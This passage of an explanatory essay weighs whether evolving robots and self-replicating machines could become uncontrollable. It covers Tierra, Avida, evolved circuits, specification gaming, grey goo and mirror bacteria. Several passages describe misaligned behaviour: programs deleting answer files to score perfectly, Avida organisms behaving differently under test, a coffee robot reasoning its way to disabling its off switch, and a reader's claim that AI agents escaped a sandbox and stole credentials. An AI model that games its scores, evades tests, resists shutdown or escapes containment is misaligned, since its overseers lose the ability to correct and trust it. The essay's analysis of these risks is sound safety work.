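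This definition is a poor guide to danger. A system whose products became too complex for people to understand would no longer be open-ended for human observers, because those products would not be learnable. The system could therefore lose the label just as it became harder to control. A program that only plays Go could still qualify as open-ended.

### Parasites in Tierra and logic in Avida

The best-known attempts to create open-ended evolution used computer programs rather than robots. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) lists two of them, Tierra and Avida, among the systems that current research builds on.

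The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra because he thought most simulations of evolution could not surprise anyone. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) complained that their designers usually fixed the genes, the possible versions of each gene and the fitness function in advance, and he called such simulations "dead ended". In Tierra, each organism was a program that had to copy itself, written in a language of 32 instructions. Programs competed for processor time and for space in a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. When the memory was nearly full, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Mutations were random changes to the code.

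Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The program found its parts by searching for short patterns that served as labels. The label for the end of the program differed by one bit from the label for the start of the copying routine, so a mutation in that bit could turn the copying label into a second end label. The mutant then measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only the first 45 to its offspring, which therefore lacked the copying routine.

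The shortened program, with 45 instructions, could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run each other's code without overwriting it, so when the program searched for a copying routine, it could find one in a neighbour and use it. It had become a parasite, and because it was shorter, it could outcompete its host.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Later, "hyper-parasites" evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, which cheating programs then invaded. According to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, the smallest program to evolve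 had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, while the largest had more than 23,000.

Ray had not written any of these relationships into the system, but he had limited what the programs could affect. Tierra was a simulated computer, so its organisms were only data on the real one and could not run outside the simulation. Ray chose this arrangement partly because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. However the parasites evolved, they could only take processor time and memory from other programs in Tierra.

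Avida gave researchers more control over what evolution rewarded. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started with 50-instruction programs that could copy themselves but could not do any logic. A program received more processing power if it performed any of nine logical operations on strings of ones and zeros, and harder operations brought larger increases. Performing the hardest, EQU, which marks every position where two strings match, multiplied a program's processing power by 32.

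EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation and found that EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change. When they disabled that program's 60 instructions one at a time, they found that 35 were essential for EQU. The mutation immediately before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler logical operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half, so selection would normally have removed the resulting design. But EQU depended on that mutation, and disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

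### Whether digital evolution levels off

Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, but later researchers doubted this. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out", while life on Earth has kept producing new forms for about four billion years. The paper also says it is widely believed that the version of Tierra it examined does not show open-ended growth in complexity. Such a belief among specialists is some evidence, but measurements of the decline over a series of long runs would be stronger evidence.

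There are also good reasons to expect a slowdown. Taylor describes Tierra's environment as very impoverished. Its programs had little to interact with except one another, so they could evolve new ways to exploit their neighbours but not find anything like a new food source. In the Avida experiment, the researchers rewarded only nine operations. The lineage they traced could perform all nine by its 306th change, and after that a program could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

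If the poor environments caused the slowdown, the same programming languages might produce much more in a richer world. The levelling off of Tierra and Avida is therefore weak evidence that evolving machines in general will stop improving. It is better evidence about machines in equally simple surroundings, such as the robots in existing experiments.

### Why a fixed format does not mean limited abilities

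The argument from limited parameters works for the five-cube crawlers because every design in the space has the same limitations. Other systems with a short list of parts or a fixed code can be less limited. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, but they could form 32⁸⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, different programs of 80 instructions. More importantly, those programs could do different kinds of things. Ray notes that similar instruction sets are capable of universal computation, meaning they can carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough memory and time. He concludes that evolving programs should be able to reach any level of complexity. The language allows this in principle, but Tierra's memory of 60,000 instructions put a much lower limit on what could evolve there.

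Neural networks illustrate the same point. A network of a given size is a fixed-length list of numbers, and training changes the numbers without changing the format. Depending on the numbers, the same network might steer a robot towards a light or away from it. In a very large network, such as a language model, the numbers can encode the ability to write working software. Nobody could tell from the length of the list which abilities a particular network had.

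Suppose engineers keep the invented crawler's five cubes but replace its motor settings with a small computer that can run any program, and add a radio. The robot would still be too weak to lift a brick, but its evolved program could now send commands to other machines. A limit on the robot's body would no longer limit what it could cause to happen.

Taylor identifies another way a list of parts can be misleading, which is that each physical part has many properties. A metal rod in a robot's leg has a weight and a stiffness, but it also conducts electricity and can act as an aerial. Evolution can use any of these properties, including ones the designers left out of their model. Taylor writes that the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial evolution have come from physical systems, and one of his examples is an electronic circuit that evolved into a radio. In such cases the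 design space contains the same arrangements of parts as before, but the designers had underestimated what some of them could do.

This is a reason to treat evolution in hardware differently from evolution in simulation. A simulated creature can use only the physics programmed into the simulation, including any errors, while a physical robot can use all of real physics. In practice, robots made of five cubes and some glue have few ways to gain an unforeseen ability, and none of the Cambridge crawlers is known to have gained one. The risk grows with the variety of the parts and the number of ways they can interact.

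How far evolution can go also depends on how the parts combine. Taylor contrasts joining batteries in series, which simply raises the voltage, with rearranging the instructions of a computer program, which can make it do something entirely new. A robot made from a hundred identical blocks might have a larger design space but far fewer surprising designs than one made from ten sensors, motors and processors.

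### What the space contains, and what evolution can reach

Asking whether the design space contains any dangerous designs, and whether evolution could reach them, is more useful than counting designs or parameters, which cannot show whether an evolving system is safe. What a space contains and what evolution can reach also matter to researchers who want evolution to be more creative. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* lists five requirements, including a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and a series of mutations that leads from one viable individual to another.

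With a restricted code, engineers can sometimes rule out danger completely. They do not have to test all 1.6 × 10¹⁵ five-cube crawlers to know that none of them can manufacture a motor. If the code can express any program, engineers cannot establish that the whole space is safe by inspecting the code. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. Engineers can still prove some individual programs safe, or limit what every program can affect, as Ray did with Tierra.

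Whether evolution finds the dangerous designs in a fixed space depends strongly on what people reward, as Lenski and colleagues' experiment shows. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible Avida programs of 50 instructions, and each population tested only around ten million. When the researchers rewarded all nine logical operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, the most complex of them. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, even though those populations tested more programs on average. The language and the mutations were the same in both cases. Without a reward for the simpler operations, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could be built.

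No particular intermediate step was necessary. In separate tests, the researchers also withdrew the reward for each simpler operation and each pair of them, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Lenski and colleagues conclude that there must be very many paths to it. Blocking one or two routes to a dangerous ability may therefore achieve little if many others remain.

The 50 failures do not show that EQU could not have evolved either. If each population had a 5 per cent chance of evolving it, all 50 would still fail about one time in thirteen. A dangerous design with the same odds might not appear in a long series of tests, then appear when someone ran the system on a larger scale. The odds could also change if evolution could alter how mutation and copying work.

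The largest example of such a search is life on Earth. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, note that biological evolution produced human minds even though it rewarded only survival and reproduction, not intelligence itself. They suggest that the results of open-ended search may be too far removed from its starting conditions to predict, but that the search may also have regularities researchers could learn to exploit. We have only one history of life to study, so it is hard to judge how likely human intelligence was. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that it would probably not evolve again if life started over, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

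This uncertainty hardly matters for the robots built so far, because their design spaces contain nothing that could threaten humanity. It would matter for a robot with a general-purpose controller, a wide range of parts and a connection to other machines. Its design space might well contain dangerous designs, and its builders would have to rely on evolution not reaching them. They could not be confident of this just because the code was fixed, since the outcome would depend on how long the search ran, what its environment offered and which abilities people chose to reward.

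## Does a narrow task keep an evolving system harmless?

Builders who cannot inspect every design can still choose what to reward, and so far they have mostly rewarded harmless things. The Cambridge robot arm based new designs on its fastest crawlers. Planning, knowledge of the world and resistance to shutdown would not have made a crawler faster, so selection did not favour them. This argument from task scope works well for those crawlers, which had no sensors and repeated one movement until somebody stopped them.

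To resist shutdown on purpose, a robot would need an internal model of the world that included the switch. It would have to predict what would happen if someone pressed the switch, and then choose an action to prevent it. A controller that only times the swing of a motor can't do any of this.

### Why a planner might resist being switched off

The best-known argument that a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behaviour is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro developed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. According to this argument, agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

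A hypothetical robot scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it sets out immediately, its expected score is 0.8. If it first disables the switch, its expected score is 1, minus any penalty for the detour. Disabling the switch therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the penalty is below 0.2, even though the robot earns no points for survival itself. The same reasoning applies to almost any task that a robot cannot finish while switched off.

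Ecoffet and colleagues describe the extreme case, an imagined superintelligence that takes over the planet's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The scenario depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's ability does not determine its goals, so a highly capable agent could pursue a pointless goal.

But only a planner can do this calculation, because finding the extra 0.2 requires a model of the switch. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to fear a robot with a capable general-purpose planner, even if its task is narrow, but almost no reason to fear a crawler.

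Selection on a narrow task could produce such a planner if planning raised the score. Planning would hardly help on a flat laboratory floor, but it might help a robot that had to gather fruit in a forest. The robot's goal might also differ from the score that produced it. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the incentives that drive a search from the incentives of the agents it creates. Biological evolution favoured reproduction, for example, but people pursue sex for its own sake and use birth control. In the same way, a robot that evolved to gather fruit might pursue something that merely accompanied high scores during its evolution, without its builders knowing what that was.

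### Boudry's chess argument

The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He used chess to answer an objection from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had argued that breeding animals is a poor guide to breeding AI. In their view, farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easily people can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, they argued, and people stay in control because their cognitive ability is superior.

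Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades. The programs now far outplay the best grandmasters, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that intelligence does not automatically bring a drive for self-preservation or dominance. Somebody has to program that drive, or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are good evidence that a system can be skilled at a difficult planning task without having goals outside it. They even pursue the kind of intermediate goals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, such as protecting the king and capturing pieces. But they pursue them only on the board, because their model of the world contains nothing else.

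A chess program can only name moves in a game, so it has no means of resisting its operator. The fact that none has resisted is therefore weak evidence about whether a robot that can move around a room or send messages would resist.

Even a game can be less contained than its designers think. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes a 1997 student tournament in which programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could name squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games, because the opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to expand their stored boards to include the distant square. The network could only name squares and had no information about computers. Its moves still affected something outside the game, though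 only the opposing program.

Boudry also argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" is used for two different things, the persistent drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems. Two readers objected in the comments, citing a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One wrote that AI agents running on OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated computing environment, stolen credentials and hacked the company without human help. The reader argued that an AI can act against people without malice, simply by being very good at pursuing its task. Agents that can exploit software flaws and reach other computers are much closer than chess programs to the systems that worry Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

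Evolving robots do not fall clearly on either side of Boudry's distinction. In the Cambridge experiment, switching off a crawler after its test made no difference to whether its genes survived. But suppose robots share an arena and can reproduce only while they are running. A robot that happened to roll away from approaching people would stay on longer and leave more offspring. The habit could spread even if no robot had a model of a switch. Chess programs never faced this kind of selection, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that robots under such selection would be safe.

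### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A narrow score may not even produce the narrow behaviour the builders want. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such failures from digital evolution researchers. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. The collection shows that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often, because the contributors were asked for surprising stories.

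In one of the best-known failures, Karl Sims wanted his simulated creatures to walk or crawl, so he scored their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which produced high speed with very little control. Some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

Repairing a score can open a new loophole. Another researcher, Krcah, wanted simulated creatures to jump and first scored the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. A creature evolved with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored almost ten times better, although they did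 not jump.

Evolved software has affected more than its own performance. In one project, researchers evolved programs to produce a particular output and stored the correct answers in text files. One program deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the scoring code gave every program in the population a perfect score. Nobody had rewarded deleting files as such, but the programs had permission to do it. The damage stayed within the experiment only because the programs could not reach anything more valuable.

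### Passing the test without a plan

An experiment with Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Lenski and colleagues evolved EQU, came closer to a failure of control. Charles Ofria wanted to study how the programs cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop their replication rates from improving. Avida paused after each mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, Avida removed it.

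Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test never recorded their higher speed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria then randomised the test inputs to match those in the main population. This slowed the improvement but didn't stop it, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still gain from faster replication if it passed. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring organisms in the main population and removing any that replicated faster than their ancestors.

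These programs had no model of Ofria, the test or their own removal. The test selected for programs that behaved differently while it was measuring them. The argument from task scope is right that a system without a model of the world cannot form a strategy, but selection can give it behaviour that has the same effect as one.

Physical robots can evolve misleading behaviour too. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments with small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, that earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Red lights marked both, and the robots could tell food from poison only up close. Each robot also had a blue light. When some robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine their blue lights near the poison. With only two wheels and a lamp, the robots could mislead each other but could not have done anyone much harm.

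### A radio that nobody designed

Evolving hardware can exploit whatever is in the room, as the circuit that Taylor mentions did when it evolved into a radio.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical signal. A computer opened and closed switches between ten transistors to create each circuit, then measured the output 20 times over two thousandths of a second. If the average frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

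fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The target frequency was 25,000 Hz. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the circuit reaches the target. Below 60 Hz, a circuit scored only a.

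A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so Layzell gave evolution something to build on by rewarding the strength of any output, even noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to score well during the very short measurement.

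The formula rewarded a steady signal, whatever its source. The receivers could do no harm because their output went only to the measuring equipment. But they show that a builder can't rule out a radio just by checking a machine's parts list.

Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on equipment that was not meant to be part of them. One stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe it, and some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

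### A chip that used more than its wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit that behaved as he wanted by means he did not expect. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose logic cells a computer can reconnect. The circuit had to tell a 1,000 Hz tone from a 10,000 Hz one, and candidates scored higher when their average output voltages for the two tones were further apart.

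Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a square of 100 cells. Thompson allowed no clock or external timing parts, even though each cell responded about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated. A population of 50 circuits evolved for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit seemed to separate the tones perfectly.

Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without affecting performance, which left only 32 cells that mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that circuit designers normally leave out of their models.

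The circuit also came to depend on local conditions. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it evolved, but became unreliable when it was hotter or colder. When the circuit was moved to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and the population needed another 100 generations to recover perfect performance.

The chip, rather than the score, made the experiment safe. The circuit had a single output, and the chip was designed so that no configuration could damage it. Thompson could therefore let evolution try any configuration.

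### What the task limits and what the environment limits

A narrow task limits what selection rewards, but a design can earn that reward by any means its environment allows. The table lists what each exploit used and how far its effects reached.

| System | What it used that the researchers had not planned for | Furthest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | The energy of a tall starting position | A misleading score |
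| Noughts-and-crosses player | The way rival programs stored the board | Crashed rival programs |
| File-deleting program | Permission to delete the answers | Lost files and false marks for the whole population |
| Avida organisms | The inputs that marked the test | Faster replication inside Avida |
| Evolved radio | Signals from nearby computers | Its own output voltage |
| Thompson's chip | Probably coupling between cells without a wired connection | Its own output voltage |

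All six scores were narrow, but the effects differed because the systems had access to different things. If the noughts-and-crosses player had shared a computer with a hospital's records system, the same move might have crashed something important.

Only some physical machines can exploit their surroundings as the radio did. According to Bird and Layzell, selection can form a new sensor when the device is physical, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of influence. The Cambridge crawlers met the first condition but hardly met the other two, because a motor cube could only swing and a wooden cube could only add shape and weight.

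Disabling a part may not remove an ability. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm's movements evolved to move a small box. The researchers disabled the gripper's ability to open and close, expecting the arm only to push the box around. But some of the evolved movements struck the box at an angle that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

### When a local accident becomes a disaster

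Eiben and colleagues describe a maladaptation risk, in which robots succeed at their task by harming people. This is a case of a system exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored, but with a robot that can act physically. The amount of harm depends on how strong the robots are, how many there are and what they have access to.

A stronger robot can do more damage. A crawler made of small cubes might knock over a cup, while a construction robot with the same faulty fitness score could knock down a wall. A single strong machine could kill people, but the accident would remain local as long as the machine could not spread or control other machines.

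A fault that is rare in one robot can cause frequent accidents when many robots share it. Suppose an evolved robot causes a serious accident once every 1,000 working hours on average. A builder who tests it for 100 hours has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident. If 10,000 such robots then go to work, they will cause about ten accidents an hour. Evolution makes the problem worse if the fault raises the score, because selection copies it into more robots. The Avida experiment also raises the possibility that robots behave well in the test arena and differently outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from designs that behave unexpectedly when people move them from simulation to the real world.

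Access can matter more than strength or numbers. A weak robot that can open a valve at a chemical plant could do more damage than a strong one in an empty field. Planning ability would also make the greatest difference to access, because a capable planner could look for useful connections to other machines instead of finding them by chance.

A faulty robot could threaten humanity only if it had access to something with worldwide effects, or if such robots became so numerous and hard to stop that people could not recover. A narrow crawling task makes both very unlikely for robots like the Cambridge crawlers, whose bodies and surroundings gave them no means of doing either. The same task would protect people much less from robots that could build copies of themselves, because each copy would make their genes more likely to survive, whatever their builders had meant to reward.

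## Could evolving robots multiply out of control?

Runaway multiplication does not require intelligence, only a reproduction number above 1. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of offspring per individual that survive and reproduce in their turn. If a population starts with N₀ individuals, its expected size after t generations is

Nₜ = N₀ × Rᵗ.

Suppose 100 robots can copy themselves, and R is the average number of copies per robot that survive to reproduce. If R is 0.9, fewer than one robot will be left on average after 50 generations. If R is 1.1, there will be about 11,700. The robots in the two cases might look identical. If each robot makes two copies in its working life, R is 0.9 when 45 per cent of the copies survive to reproduce, and 1.1 when 55 per cent do.

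The speed of growth also depends on how long a generation takes. At an R of 1.1, a population doubles about every seven generations, or every week if robots copy themselves daily and every seven years if they do so yearly. People can also lower R by destroying robots before they reproduce. The population shrinks if people destroy more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of each generation. That fraction is 9 per cent when R is 1.1, half when R is 2, and 90 per cent when R is 10.

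Engineers who want self-replicating machines often leave losses out of their calculations. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) considers machines on the Moon that each make two copies per generation and keep working, so the population triples each generation. After 13 generations, one machine has become 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. The paper's formula gives about two million because it adds up the totals for all 13 generations. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect real replicators to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. The population can still grow if each machine leaves more than one working replacement before it fails.

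### The part that robots cannot make

Robots also need parts. Suppose that each robot needs one computer chip, that only people can make the chips, and that the 100 robots have a store of 10,000. At an R of 1.1, they will run out in the 25th generation. At an R of 2, they will run out in the sixth. Either way, they can build only 10,000 more robots. If they salvage chips from worn-out robots, the population can last longer, but it can never exceed 10,100 at one time.

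This cap depends on limiting the robots' access to chips. Robots that could remove and reuse the chips in cars, phones and washing machines would have a far larger supply. That supply would still be finite, and people could stop adding to it.

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, energy and assembly that a self-replicating machine can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information. A fully closed system could make all its own components, power the work and control every step. They know of no logical reason why a machine could not do this.

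Partial closure is easier. Freitas and Merkle report that early studies of space manufacturing estimated that factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, though these factories were not meant to copy themselves. The rest are "vitamin parts", such as ball bearings, precision instruments and especially microelectronics, since a chip plant needs several tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips.

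Closure of 96 per cent would be a great success for a space agency because it would cut the cargo from Earth by a factor of 25. But a robot would still depend on outside supplies, because it cannot work without its chip. That dependence limits a population only if the missing part is scarce. Humans, unlike most other vertebrates, cannot make vitamin C, but they have multiplied into the billions because they can get it from food.

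Closure for a product is also different from closure for the factory that makes it. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. It came close to full closure for cars, but it did not build copies of itself, and people ran it.

### From von Neumann's machine to a factory on the Moon

John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could, in theory, copy itself. One objection was that the machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever.

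*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a machine, imagined by von Neumann, that builds copies of itself. It moves around in a "sea" of spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and throws it back if it isn't needed. It joins the parts it needs until it has built a duplicate with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the duplicate on. The tape does not need to describe itself, because the machine first follows it as instructions and then copies it.

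Von Neumann later worked out a rigorous version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. He proved that a machine on this grid could do any calculation a general-purpose computer can and build any machine the available parts allow, including a copy of itself.

The proof showed that self-replication is logically possible, but it didn't solve the engineering problem, because the sea supplies finished parts. Von Neumann knew that starting with parts that were already complex could make the problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. The Molecubes did more, but they too relied on finished parts. Von Neumann also did little work on whether a line of self-copying machines could improve over time.

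In a 1980 summer study for NASA, a team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would use local materials to grow into a system that could manufacture goods and copy itself. Freitas and Merkle illustrate the appeal of self-copying with a plan to make a million tons of lunar solar cells. A 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If each plant could copy itself in a year and did nothing else for the first ten years, there would be 1,024 plants, which could then make all the cells in about six years.

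According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team divided closure into three questions: whether the factory could make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The team found no shortcut to full closure. To fill a gap, designers must add a machine, which may itself need parts the factory cannot make, so they have to repeat the check until no gaps remain.

Full closure can also make replication extremely slow. A lunar factory equipped to extract all 84 elements in common industrial use might need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to process vast amounts of soil to find the rare ones. A practical replicator would therefore have to work with fewer elements.

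The engineer Alex Ellery is trying to design a self-replicating machine. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) calls near-total closure the most critical issue for such a machine. Ellery proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. But tubes are bulky, and even a modest processor has about 2,200 logic gates, while a modern computer has about 500 million. Ellery and Eiben therefore plan to use small, fixed neural circuits instead of a conventional computer. In 2019, they reported that their work on 3D-printed motors was nearly complete but that they had not yet printed a vacuum tube. A later paper, *Curbing the Fruitfulness of Self-Replicating Machines*, still describes the printing of active computing devices as unfinished.

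### Grey goo

Closure might be easier for machines that build themselves from individual atoms, because they could have far fewer kinds of part than a chip plant. The "grey goo" on Bostrom's list of catastrophes comes from K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days.

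Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly it could happen. He estimated that the smallest plausible machine would have a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and that the carbon in all living things could supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The total mass would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². If it grew exponentially, then

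M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the time a machine takes to build its own mass. With τ at 100 seconds, the conversion would take 100 × ln(7 × 10³²), or about 7,600 seconds. That is just over two hours.

Freitas then considered what would slow the machines down. If the wind carried them from a single release point at 10 metres per second, they would need weeks to cover the Earth, though releasing them in many places could avoid this delay. A shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower. Heat was the most restrictive limit. Freitas assumed the machines would release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built.

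In his simplified model, the Earth's surface is normally at about 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, four degrees warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it received from the Sun. Machines that kept the warming to four degrees could release heat no faster than that. Freitas's figures imply that the last doubling of their mass would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, so it would take at least

5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

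or about 19 months. He gives 20 months for the whole process.

This calculation limits how fast the machines could spread without obvious warming, but it does not show that anything would stop them. If they spread fast enough to heat the planet to the boiling point of water, the last doubling could take as little as 12 days. Freitas argues that people would detect the heat early enough to respond, but his proposed response relies on people having already built defensive machines about as sophisticated as the attackers. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that such defences should be feasible but would take significant effort, and they reported that the technologist Bill Joy objected to the idea.

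Drexler came to think the fear of grey goo was distracting people from more serious issues. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he summarises a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argue that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. If they are right, manufacturers have no reason to build a machine that can feed and copy itself in the wild, but somebody might still build one as a weapon or an experiment.

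Freitas agrees that such a machine is highly unlikely to arise purely by accident. But he allows that deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps using a kind of evolutionary algorithm, might produce one, as could long, purposeful development.

### What evolution adds to replication

Evolution could raise R, or find a substitute for a missing part, but only in robots that already reproduce. The 100 robots with an R of 0.9 will have about 900 descendants in total before they die out. If one new robot in 10,000 has a heritable change that raises R to 1.1, the chance that such a variant appears is about 9 per cent. The variant will probably then die out by chance while it is still rare. If the number of offspring varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution), a single robot with an R of 1.1 has only about an 18 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. The overall chance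 of a runaway is therefore about 1.6 per cent.

If R starts at 0.99 instead, the original robots will have about 9,900 descendants, and the chance of a runaway rises to about 16 per cent. If R is zero, they will have no descendants, so evolution cannot begin. A population that almost sustains itself is therefore much more dangerous than one that cannot copy itself at all, even though both would normally die out.

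Human help complicates this, because a laboratory could build each generation, as the Cambridge one did, while selecting robots that needed less and less help. But evolution would get far only if the intermediate steps brought some advantage, as they did in Avida, where simpler logical operations earned rewards. A robot that could make one per cent of a chip would gain nothing. Taking a whole chip from a discarded appliance is a much shorter step, so robots are more likely to evolve a way to get a part from a new source than a way to manufacture it. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely, but conceivable, that robots confined to a central reproduction facility would find another way to reproduce.

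Ellery and Eiben recommend suppressing evolution in self-replicating machines, because variation would make the machines harder to control. One of their main tools is error-correcting code, which adds spare bits to the design so a machine can detect and repair copying mistakes. As a backup, they would withhold materials the machines need.

Error correction could make new variants very rare. Freitas and Merkle note that the description of a self-replicating system often takes less than a million bits. If a machine copies a million bits with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, about one copy in 1,000 will contain a mistake, so a population of two million would include about 2,000 new variants. Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ desirable. At that rate, the same population would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of containing even one new variant.

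Self-replication can therefore happen without evolution. Ellery and Eiben add that some self-replicating programs in Avida could not evolve, because every possible mutation stopped them from copying themselves. But they accept that mistakes would eventually occur in a population that kept growing. They also doubt that engineers could safely allow some evolution and steer it, because "partial control is no control". Even perfect copying would not prevent runaway multiplication, since identical machines can multiply too.

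### Mirror bacteria

In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Bodmer (2022) argues that computers can never be an existential threat unless they can self-replicate or they accidentally start a nuclear explosion that kills everyone. He is more worried about an engineered virus, because it could reproduce. The nuclear exception weakens his claim, since it means that a machine with access to dangerous equipment could be a threat without replicating. Microbes are still a useful comparison for runaway multiplication, because they already have the abilities that robots lack.

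The most alarming example is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses only one. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. It might escape both immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria, because both often recognise their targets by the shape of their molecules.

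Adamala and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought creating one would take at least a decade and a large investment. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

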